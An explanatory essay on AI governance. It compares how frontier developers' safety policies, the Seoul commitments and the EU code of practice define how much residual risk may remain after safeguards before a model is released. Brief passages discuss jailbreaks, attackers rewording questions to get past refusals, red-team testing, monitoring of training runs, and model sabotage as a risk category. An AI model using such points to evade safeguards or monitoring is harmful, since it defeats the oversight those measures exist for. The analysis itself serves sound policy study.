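# How much risk may remain after safeguards before an AI model is deployed

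## How release is made conditional on safeguards, and what risk remains

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that set out how they will test a new model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. The abilities that concern them most are help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research itself. The policies usually allow the release of a model with such abilities on the condition that safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), limiting who may use it, monitoring its use, or protecting its weights (the file of numbers that lets anyone with a copy run the model). No safeguard works perfectly, so some risk remains,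 called the residual risk. A safety policy has to settle, openly or by default, how much residual risk the company may accept and still release the model.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Many of them were keeping a promise to publish such policies, which sixteen companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more made later.

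### The if-then form

The policies share a conditional structure, the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if Y is not ready, the company delays deployment, or even development, until it is. Most policies express X as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the policy requires safeguards before deployment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is an introduction to this structure.

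The Carnegie paper works through one case in detail. Its threshold, or tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in the field; a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. Once a model reaches the tripwire, the company may deploy it only in ways that would make a determined attacker "reliably fail" to get such advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that cannot meet these requirements should neither deploy nor store the model.

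Part of the attraction is political, because people who expect such a model soon and people who never expect one can sign the same commitment. The sceptics expect it to require little of them beyond running the tests.

Most policies tie the condition to what a model can do, rather than directly to the risk it poses. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compares the options and presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record and must account for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy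 to measure but is a poor guide to danger.

An important drawback of the compromise is that a capability threshold doesn't set how much risk may remain after a company has acted. The Forum defines the threshold as the point at which a model *without* safeguards may pose unacceptable risk, so it determines only when a company must act. A policy must state the limit on remaining risk separately.

### A long condition and a short requirement

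That separate statement is often thin. In the Carnegie paper itself, the discussion of the "if" runs through four kinds of test, from the ideal to the practical:

- an experiment in which novices try to make a weapon with the model's help while a control group tries without it (impractical, for obvious reasons);
- laboratory tasks that imitate the hardest steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen;
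- trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, to find out where advice helps most;
- simple question sets that a model must at least be able to answer before anyone need worry.

The paper also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when a model nears the tripwire and not only when it has clearly crossed it. It gives far less detail about the safeguards than about the tripwires. For deployment, it proposes red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards and approve them only if they can't get through. It doesn't specify how long the testers should try or how rare a successful attack would have to be, and it lists whether safeguards are sufficient among the field's "huge open questions". Karnofsky (2024) followed it three months later with a second paper, on the choice of tripwires.

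Company policies also tend to define dangerous capabilities more precisely than what safeguards must achieve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes passages from twelve policies. Some of the capability thresholds are concrete. Magic, a developer of coding models, describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts a model as critical for self-improvement if, among other signs, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. The policies describe what safeguards must achieve in more general terms, such as "sufficiently minimize" (OpenAI), "acceptable level" (Google DeepMind)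 and "moderate levels" (Meta). In a footnote to the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR wrote that there is no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve policies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In the researchers' view, a sound policy pairs each threshold for danger with a threshold for safeguards, and shows, by modelling how harm would occur, that a company which meets the safeguard threshold keeps residual risk below the most it is willing to tolerate. No policy scored above 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks of wording that get a model to break its own rules. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance,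 and none showed in advance that its pairs of thresholds would keep residual risk within that tolerance.

The claim that no company specifies a measurable safeguard threshold goes slightly too far, because xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. However, the share of questions answered does not directly measure the probability of harm. Most policies are also imprecise about capabilities, with eight of the twelve scoring 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. OpenAI's verbal description of what safeguards should do scored 75%, higher than any company's verbal description of its capability thresholds. The policies mostly lack a measure of whether safeguards succeed, more than a description of the safeguards. The grades apply only to published documents, and a company may work to an internal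 limit that it does not publish. The researchers also call their grading standard aspirational, and they graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

Anthropic attributes the imbalance to the difficulty of specifying the right safeguards for models several generations away. In a post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it defined its first levels of safeguards in detail and deliberately left the higher ones largely undefined. The company also found it harder than it had expected to determine whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic applied the stricter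 safeguards anyway, as a precaution. When a company cannot use the capability threshold to judge how dangerous its model is, safety depends much more on how well the safeguards work.

### Baseline, unmitigated and residual risk

To say how well they work, one needs three quantities, each for the same kind of harm over the same period. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the model. Policies differ on what they measure it against (a world without AI, say, or one with last year's models), and the choice can change the verdict. Unmitigated risk, which some policies call inherent risk, is the risk the model would pose with no safeguards at all. Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place. Write *e* for the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove, and the three fit together as follows:

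residual = baseline + (1 − *e*) × (unmitigated − baseline)

Residual risk equals unmitigated risk when *e* is zero and falls to the baseline when *e* is 100%. Under this formula, safeguards can't reduce risk below the baseline. That seems right for safeguards that only stop a model from helping attackers, but any help the model gives defenders would have to be counted separately.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack by one particular route is 0.1% a year without the model, and would be 1.0% a year if the company released the model without safeguards. The model would then add 0.9 percentage points. Safeguards that remove 90% of this addition leave 0.09 points, so the residual risk is 0.1% + 0.09% = 0.19% a year.

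| Share of added risk removed (*e*) | Residual risk per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.109% | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.10% | 1 |

The company could truthfully say that its safeguards cut the yearly risk by about four fifths, from 1.0% to 0.19%. A critic could also truthfully say that the release almost doubled the risk people faced before. The company is comparing 0.19% with the risk of releasing the model without safeguards, while the critic is comparing it with the risk before the release. Only a standard can determine which comparison to base the release decision on.

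The formula also implies that if a more capable model poses more unmitigated risk, safeguards of the same quality will leave more residual risk. Suppose the company's next model would pose an unmitigated risk of 2.0%. The same quality of safeguards would leave 0.29%, and to get back to 0.19% the company would have to raise *e* from 90% to about 95%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% assuming also that developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and that major economies required DNA-synthesis companies to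 screen customers and orders. These forecasts roughly fit the formula, and give an *e* of about 89% and a residual risk one third above the baseline.

These figures should not carry much weight beyond that. Governments would have to require the screening of DNA orders, so the 89% does not depend on AI developers alone. The 0.3% is the experts' forecast for 2028 with the AI they expected by then, not a forecast for a world without the model. Most forecasters have since slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, after a laboratory trial in mid-2025 of how much language models help people with practical biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

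Some related terms are easy to confuse with these. Uplift is the increase in one person's chance of causing harm from using the model, whereas the added risk in the formula also depends on how many people try. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a particular baseline, the other models and tools already available. The circumvention rate is the share of determined misuse attempts that get past the safeguards. It equals 1 − *e* only under further assumptions, for instance that attackers do not try again after a failed attempt. Without such assumptions, a 10% circumvention rate need not leave exactly 10% of the added risk.

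In practice a company has to estimate *e*, and a small error can noticeably change the residual risk. If the true value in the invented example were 85% instead of 90%, residual risk would be 0.235%, about a quarter higher than the company believed. A careful company therefore keeps a gap, called a safety margin, between its estimated risk and its limit. It can defend the estimate in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That argument also requires a definition of "safe enough".

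### Five standards a policy could adopt

A policy could give it one of at least five:

1. Some reduction: the safeguards must bring risk below its unmitigated level, by an amount that the policy does not specify.
2. Return to baseline: residual risk must be no higher, or not significantly higher, than baseline risk.
3. An acceptable level: residual risk must fall below a level that someone has judged acceptable, whether or not the policy states that level.
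4. No worse than rival models: the model must pose no more risk than comparable models that other companies already offer.
5. Required controls: the company must install a given list of safeguards, and the policy states no outcome that they have to achieve.

Whether the invented model, with its residual risk of 0.19%, may be released depends on the standard. It meets a standard that requires only some reduction in risk, and would do so even if its safeguards had lowered the risk only to 0.9%. It fails a return-to-baseline standard unless a risk almost twice the baseline counts as "not significantly higher". Under an acceptable-level standard, the result depends on the level chosen. The policy may contain a risk target, meaning a numerical limit on the probability or expected amount of a defined harm over a defined period. A target of 0.2% a year would allow release with hardly any safety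 margin, and a target of 0.15% would prevent it. If the policy states no number, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passes. If a rival already sells a model that leaves a risk of 0.5%, a no-worse-than-rivals standard would allow the company to release its own, even if it first weakened its safeguards a little. Under a list of required controls, the residual risk is not considered, and the company may release the model as soon as the listed safeguards are running, whether they remove 90% of the added risk or half of it.

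## What developers' policies require of safeguards

Most developers' policies require safeguards to reduce risk to an acceptable level without specifying that level. The requirement is usually a single sentence, and its exact wording matters because little else in the policy limits the residual risk. The wording also changes between versions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its policy again.

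### OpenAI's 2023 ceiling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a simpler release rule than the version that replaced it. Staff were to grade each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grades with safeguards were all medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

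OpenAI allowed residual risk to rise above the baseline, as long as it stayed below the "high" capability threshold. In the weapons category, a "low" model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, so it added almost nothing to the existing risk. A "medium" model gave experts meaningfully better help with making a known weapon. A "high" model could give that kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. This was an acceptable-level standard, with the level stated as a capability rather than a probability of harm.

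OpenAI planned to measure the effect of safeguards by running the same tests on the model with and without them and comparing the grades. This comparison can't measure the many safeguards that leave the model's answers unchanged, such as monitoring and banning accounts. The beta suggested that restricting a model to trusted customers might bring its grade back down to medium, but a capability test gives the same result whoever the customers are. Refusals can also make the results misleading. A model that refuses a tester's question may answer it once an attacker has reworded it, so a low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it refused to answer. OpenAI intended to test the safeguarded model under the worst conditions it knew of, which would have reduced this error but not removed it.

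### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) abandoned this method of rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model, which its change log calls a "flawed approach". OpenAI also removed the low and medium grades, which it said had played no part in its work, leaving two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm".

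The phrase combines minimising a risk, which literally means making it as small as possible, with reducing it sufficiently, which means making it small enough for some purpose that OpenAI does not name here. Two other passages support the second meaning. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk "net of safeguards", and it recommends the longer-term work needed to keep residual risks "at acceptable levels". Version 2 therefore also requires risk to be kept to an acceptable level, but does not specify that level.

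Under OpenAI's policy, staff first list the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a pass mark, called an "efficacy threshold". They put the results into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. The advisory group weighs the report against the model's capabilities, the harm it could cause and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group can then ask for more testing, find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, or recommend deployment. It can recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient.

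The pass mark could have made the standard measurable. However, OpenAI doesn't say how high it must be, and doesn't publish any. An appendix lists things that OpenAI might measure, including:

- how often testers get past the safeguards for a given amount of effort;
- how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak;
- how many accounts a tester can open without detection;
- how many harmful requests the monitoring systems catch, and how many of their alerts are correct.

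OpenAI sets no required result for any of these and gives no method for combining them into an estimate of residual risk, which the advisory group has to judge. The definition is circular in places. For example, monitoring counts as adequate if it stops malicious users within "an acceptable time frame" and before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm".

When it published version 2, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). That describes the procedure fairly, since staff must now consider each route to harm separately and can count safeguards that a capability test would miss. It describes the result less accurately, because version 2 removed the ceiling. Under the beta, an outsider with access to a released model could test whether it still gave a novice meaningful help with a weapon. If it clearly did, OpenAI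 had broken its rule. Under version 2, the same finding would show a weakness in one safeguard. OpenAI could reply that monitoring or access limits made up for it, and the outsider could not check this without the Safeguards Report.

Outside checks also became more conditional. In the beta, OpenAI wrote that independent third parties would audit its grades and the corresponding safeguards, at intervals the advisory group would set. Under version 2, third parties test the safeguards if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and if high-quality testing is available.

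Version 2 is stricter than the beta in one respect. Under the beta, OpenAI could continue to develop a model with critical capabilities once safeguards had lowered its grade to high. Version 2 requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the document does not include such a standard.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person's duties include "accepting any residual risks". The advisory group only makes recommendations, and the leadership can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Because OpenAI hasn't defined "sufficiently", these few people decide most of what the standard requires in practice.

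### A rewrite that OpenAI has not yet published

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It had not yet done so when, on 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond the current one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of OpenAI's core security document.

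The announcement contained many new controls, most of them for training and internal use. OpenAI now isolates the computers on which its models run code, and monitors all reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) in which models above a certain capability use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These controls are required and much more specific than anything in version 2, but OpenAI did not say how much risk they must remove.

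Two later OpenAI posts indicate what the rewrite may require. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access" at the research, internal use and release stages. The post calls for more evidence than version 2 did but still does not define "sufficient".

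OpenAI does not appear to have issued the new framework yet. It did not announce one in the posts on its *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November, or in its post of 18 November. The April 2025 version therefore seems to remain in force, along with its written standard for releases, "sufficiently minimize". When OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

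### Anthropic's move from a commitment to a recommendation

Anthropic originally committed to reducing risk to an acceptable level, but its policy now separates what it recommends to all developers from what it promises to do itself. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier commitment as one to reduce Anthropic's models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", whether or not other developers did the same. According to GovAI, Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

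The earlier versions never gave the acceptable level as a number. They attached a package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, to each capability threshold, and a model that reached the threshold needed the package. In practice this was close to a list of required controls, justified by the belief that the controls would make the risk acceptable. In October 2024 Anthropic outlined its planned ASL-3 package for releases:

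1. access controls suited to the expected users;
2. classifiers that check questions and answers in real time;
3. slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards;
4. a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

The company called these descriptions non-binding. Under such a system, a small change to the controls can change how much risk the company accepts without anyone saying so. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

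Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, separated recommendations from promises, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps that structure. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights.

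This is close to a return-to-baseline standard. It is more informative than "acceptable level" or "sufficiently minimize" because it specifies the quantity that must not rise. It also separates the limit on risk from the strength of the proof, so a developer could believe that its model adds no significant risk and still fail to meet the standard if its argument were weak.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether "significantly" refers to the relative or the absolute increase in risk, and the two can lead to different judgments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one would-be attacker's chance of success rises tenfold, from one in ten million to a still tiny one in a million. If a thousand such people try each year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from about 0.01% to about 0.1%.

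The recommended standard becomes more demanding as models become more dangerous. The policy covers three further thresholds:

- **New weapons.** If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, safeguards would have to hold even against well-funded teams. Security would probably need to reach level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation.
- **Sabotage.** If a model is widely trusted and has access to sensitive systems, the developer should show that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
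- **Automated research.** If a model could do the work of a large team of leading researchers, the argument should cover attackers with the backing of powerful states, and the company's own insiders up to its chief executive.

Anthropic's promises about its own conduct do not become stricter at the same rate as its recommendations. For known weapons, it promises to keep controls at least as strong as those it already has, including classifiers no weaker than its first generation. It also expects to meet the recommended standard, but says it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting. For automated research, where its recommendation is strictest, it lists several projects and expects to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk, without guaranteeing a level of safety. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it commits to require a strong argument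 and to delay development and release until it has one.

Anthropic applies a different test to its own releases. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models. In the report, the company must estimate the absolute level of risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it meets its own recommendations, and explain "whether, and if so why" it believes that the benefits justify the risks. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

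This standard compares risks with benefits, so unlike the five in the previous section, it sets no fixed limit. The more useful a model is, the more risk it can justify. In the invented example with a residual risk of 0.19% a year, the model could pass if it sped up medical research and fail if it did little more than write advertisements. Weighing risks against benefits is a reasonable way to make many public decisions, but it is harder to apply here because the company that estimates the benefits also profits from the release, and most of the people who bear the risk have no say.

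Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the new version, Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned from the start that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

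A promise still constrains a company somewhat, even if the company can withdraw it. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic would have had to delay a model with inadequate safeguards or publicly change its rule. Under version 3.4, it can release the model if it explains why the benefits justify the risk. In return, the company has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from competitors' models. It has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report.

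### Five other companies

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) treats the risk from a model below its capability thresholds as acceptable by definition. Once a model crosses a threshold, safeguards must ensure that the increase in the likelihood of severe harm is "reduced to an acceptable level". The company decides what is acceptable by asking whether its measures are proportionate to the risk.

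The definition implies that the acceptable level of risk is unlikely to be lower than the risk at the threshold itself. Suppose that a model just below the threshold, with no safeguards, would raise the yearly risk of an attack from a baseline of 0.1% to 0.4%. By definition, Google DeepMind accepts that 0.4%. It would then have little reason to reject a slightly more capable model whose safeguards also kept the risk at 0.4%. Its policy is therefore close to OpenAI's beta. A return-to-baseline standard would be stricter, because safeguards would have to bring the risk back to 0.1%, making the more capable model safer than the less capable one.

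Meta's 2025 framework required safeguards to bring a high-risk model down to "moderate" before release, which Meta defined as giving no significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome. Though worded differently, this is close to a return-to-baseline standard and to what Anthropic now recommends to the industry.

Microsoft's framework of the same year resembled OpenAI's beta. After adding safeguards to a model with high or critical capabilities, the company would evaluate it again and continue towards deployment only if the model was then rated low or medium. Like OpenAI's beta, this sets an explicit limit but makes it difficult to count safeguards that don't change the model's answers. Amazon's 2025 framework ruled out deployment until safeguards appropriately mitigated the risk, for instance by preventing malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous capability. The word "reliably"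 implies that a few successes would not rule out a release, though Amazon did not say how many would.

xAI's 2025 framework was the exception in using test scores. In addition to its limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions, it required the model to answer dishonestly less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits are clear, and an outsider with the same questions could check them. They are best described as a required control with a pass mark.

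The table summarises the wording. In the last column, "none" means that the policy contains no numerical requirement for how well safeguards must work.

| Document | Operative wording | Standard | Who decides | Number for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta, December 2023 | "medium" or below after safeguards | Acceptable level, stated as a capability | Chief executive or designee; board can reverse | None |
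| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Acceptable level, unstated | Chief executive or designee; board can reverse | None; internal pass marks |
| Anthropic, versions before 3.0 | "acceptable levels" | Acceptable level, pursued through required controls | The company | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026, for the industry | "strong argument"; not "significantly more likely" | Near return to baseline | Preferably third parties | None |
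| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026, for its own releases | risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | Comparison of risks with benefits, plus required controls | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | "reduced to an acceptable level" | Acceptable level, unstated | The company | None |
| Meta, 2025 | reduce risk to "moderate" | Near return to baseline | The company | None |
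| Microsoft, 2025 | low or medium on re-evaluation | Acceptable level, stated as a capability | The company | None |
| Amazon, 2025 | appropriately mitigate the risk | Acceptable level, unstated | The company | None |
| xAI, 2025 | fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Required control with a pass mark | The company | 1 in 20; 1 in 2 for dishonesty |

No company adopts the weakest standard, under which any reduction in risk would be enough. The words "sufficiently", "appropriately" and "acceptable" all imply a minimum reduction. But an outsider who knows only that a minimum exists can't tell whether a company has met it or has reduced the risk by less.

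### What the numbers in the policies measure

The policies contain a fair number of figures, but almost all of them describe something other than the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Number | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI, version 2 | Severity |
| More than twofold time savings for people carrying out cyberattacks | OpenAI, beta | Capability |
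| A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | OpenAI, version 2 | Capability |
| Twice the previous rate of AI progress; replacing research staff at up to five times the cost | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability |
| "X%" in sample test results | OpenAI, beta | Test performance, left blank |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions; under 1 in 2 dishonest answers | xAI | Test performance |
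| An alert within 30 minutes; about 20% extra computing | OpenAI, August 2026 | Speed and cost of a safeguard |
| A Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Timing of a procedure |

None of these figures is a probability of harm. OpenAI's severity figure comes closest to a risk target. It defines the harm the company wants to prevent and determines which dangers it tracks, but it sets no limit on the probability of that harm, so it would be compatible with a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

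The capability figures belong to the "if" half of the commitment. They help determine whether a company needs safeguards, and are not used once it does. The blanks in OpenAI's beta framework were placeholders in a sample scorecard that the company labelled illustrative. Even if OpenAI had filled them in, they would have measured capabilities, such as how many more software bugs professionals find with the model's help.

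The xAI limit is the only figure that could help an outsider estimate how much of the added risk the safeguards remove. However, a model that answers 1 in 20 restricted questions could stop more or fewer than 95% of attackers. If an attacker rewords a question ten times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. But building a weapon requires more than one answer, which lowers the attacker's chance of getting everything they need.

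In its online summary of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy itself calls for an assessment of the overall level of risk but doesn't require a figure, so a Risk Report could satisfy it with a verbal rating such as "very low".

### Whether the standard has to be vague

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, AI Lab Watch calls OpenAI's standard for High models "super vague". It approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse, but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This criticism is compatible with the score of 75% that Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI for describing what its safeguards should do. OpenAI explains in some detail what kinds of claim its safeguards must support, for example that users can't get past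 the refusals or that monitoring will catch them in time, but it doesn't say how well the evidence must support those claims.

The developers' main defence for not specifying safeguards more closely is that nobody yet knows enough to do so. Anthropic gives this reason for its own undefined safeguards, and OpenAI describes its list of safeguards as illustrative and notes that many of the techniques need more research. A rule that named particular safeguards could oblige a company to keep an outdated method or delay a better one.

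Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy found several small breaches. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and had replaced some placeholder tasks with what it considered better ones, which a strict reading of the policy might not have allowed. The company judged that these breaches posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. Although it was judging its own conduct, a three-day delay does seem a poor indicator of danger.

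These are good reasons to leave the methods open, but weaker reasons to leave the goal open. A company could promise to keep the added risk of a mass-casualty attack below a stated figure and remain free to choose and replace its safeguards. A better objection is that the company couldn't reliably tell whether it had kept that promise. Even then, it could publish a standard that is more specific than "sufficient" but falls short of a full risk target. OpenAI's procedure already requires a pass mark for each safeguard. Publishing a pass mark, for example that testers must fail to find a working jailbreak in 500 hours, would reveal little to an attacker and give outsiders something to check.

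How much the vagueness matters also depends on the kind of release. AI Lab Watch considers misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before anything larger happens, and the company can then withdraw the model. A company that sets its standard too low may therefore be able to correct it, unless it has published the weights or someone has stolen them. The first attack could also be a catastrophe.

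METR says the field has no consensus on an acceptable level of risk. This explains why a company might hesitate to name a figure, but it also means that common practice can't supply a meaning for "acceptable" when a policy leaves it undefined, as it can for "reasonable care" in an older profession. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and concludes that third parties should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. It would prefer this to happen through national regulation, with standards that countries try to harmonise, and suggests that auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments in the meantime.

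## What laws, codes and international commitments require

No current law or international commitment sets how much risk may remain after safeguards. Those that address the question let the developer choose the level. They differ in how strictly they require a model to meet that level before release, and in what a government can do if the developer exceeds it.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety policies also promised that those policies would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies would continue to develop or deploy a model only if they judged that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and would not develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation could achieve this. The full text is in AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*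 (2024).

The Seoul text is stricter than the wording of most company policies. It compares residual risk with a limit the company has set beforehand, whereas "sufficiently minimize" lets a company decide what is sufficient after seeing the test results. It is also firm about what a company does when risk exceeds the limit, while Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies they graded use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The Seoul text makes no allowance for a model's benefits, which Anthropic's current policy lets the company weigh against the risks, or for the fact that competitors' models pose the same risk.

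However, the promise is considerably weaker because a company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. A company can compare residual risk directly only with a threshold defined by an estimate of risk. It must first translate a capability threshold into a level of risk, as Google DeepMind's policy does implicitly. A threshold defined by safeguards is a list of required controls.

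The companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model stays below them. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. But the commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

Governments considered taking over part of this task. At the end of the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government. These were to include agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. That would establish when safeguards are needed, but not how much they must reduce the risk.

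### How the EU's code decides whether risk is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models make possible. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a line that all of today's leading models cross, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Act does not say how far developers must reduce the risk. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Its chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out a procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable:

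1. The developer defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and must describe capabilities, though the developer may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that they are acceptable.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
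4. It applies a safety margin. This must allow for capabilities that improve after testing, for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and for users who get past the safeguards.
5. It proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
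6. It sends a report to the Commission's AI Office with a detailed justification, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

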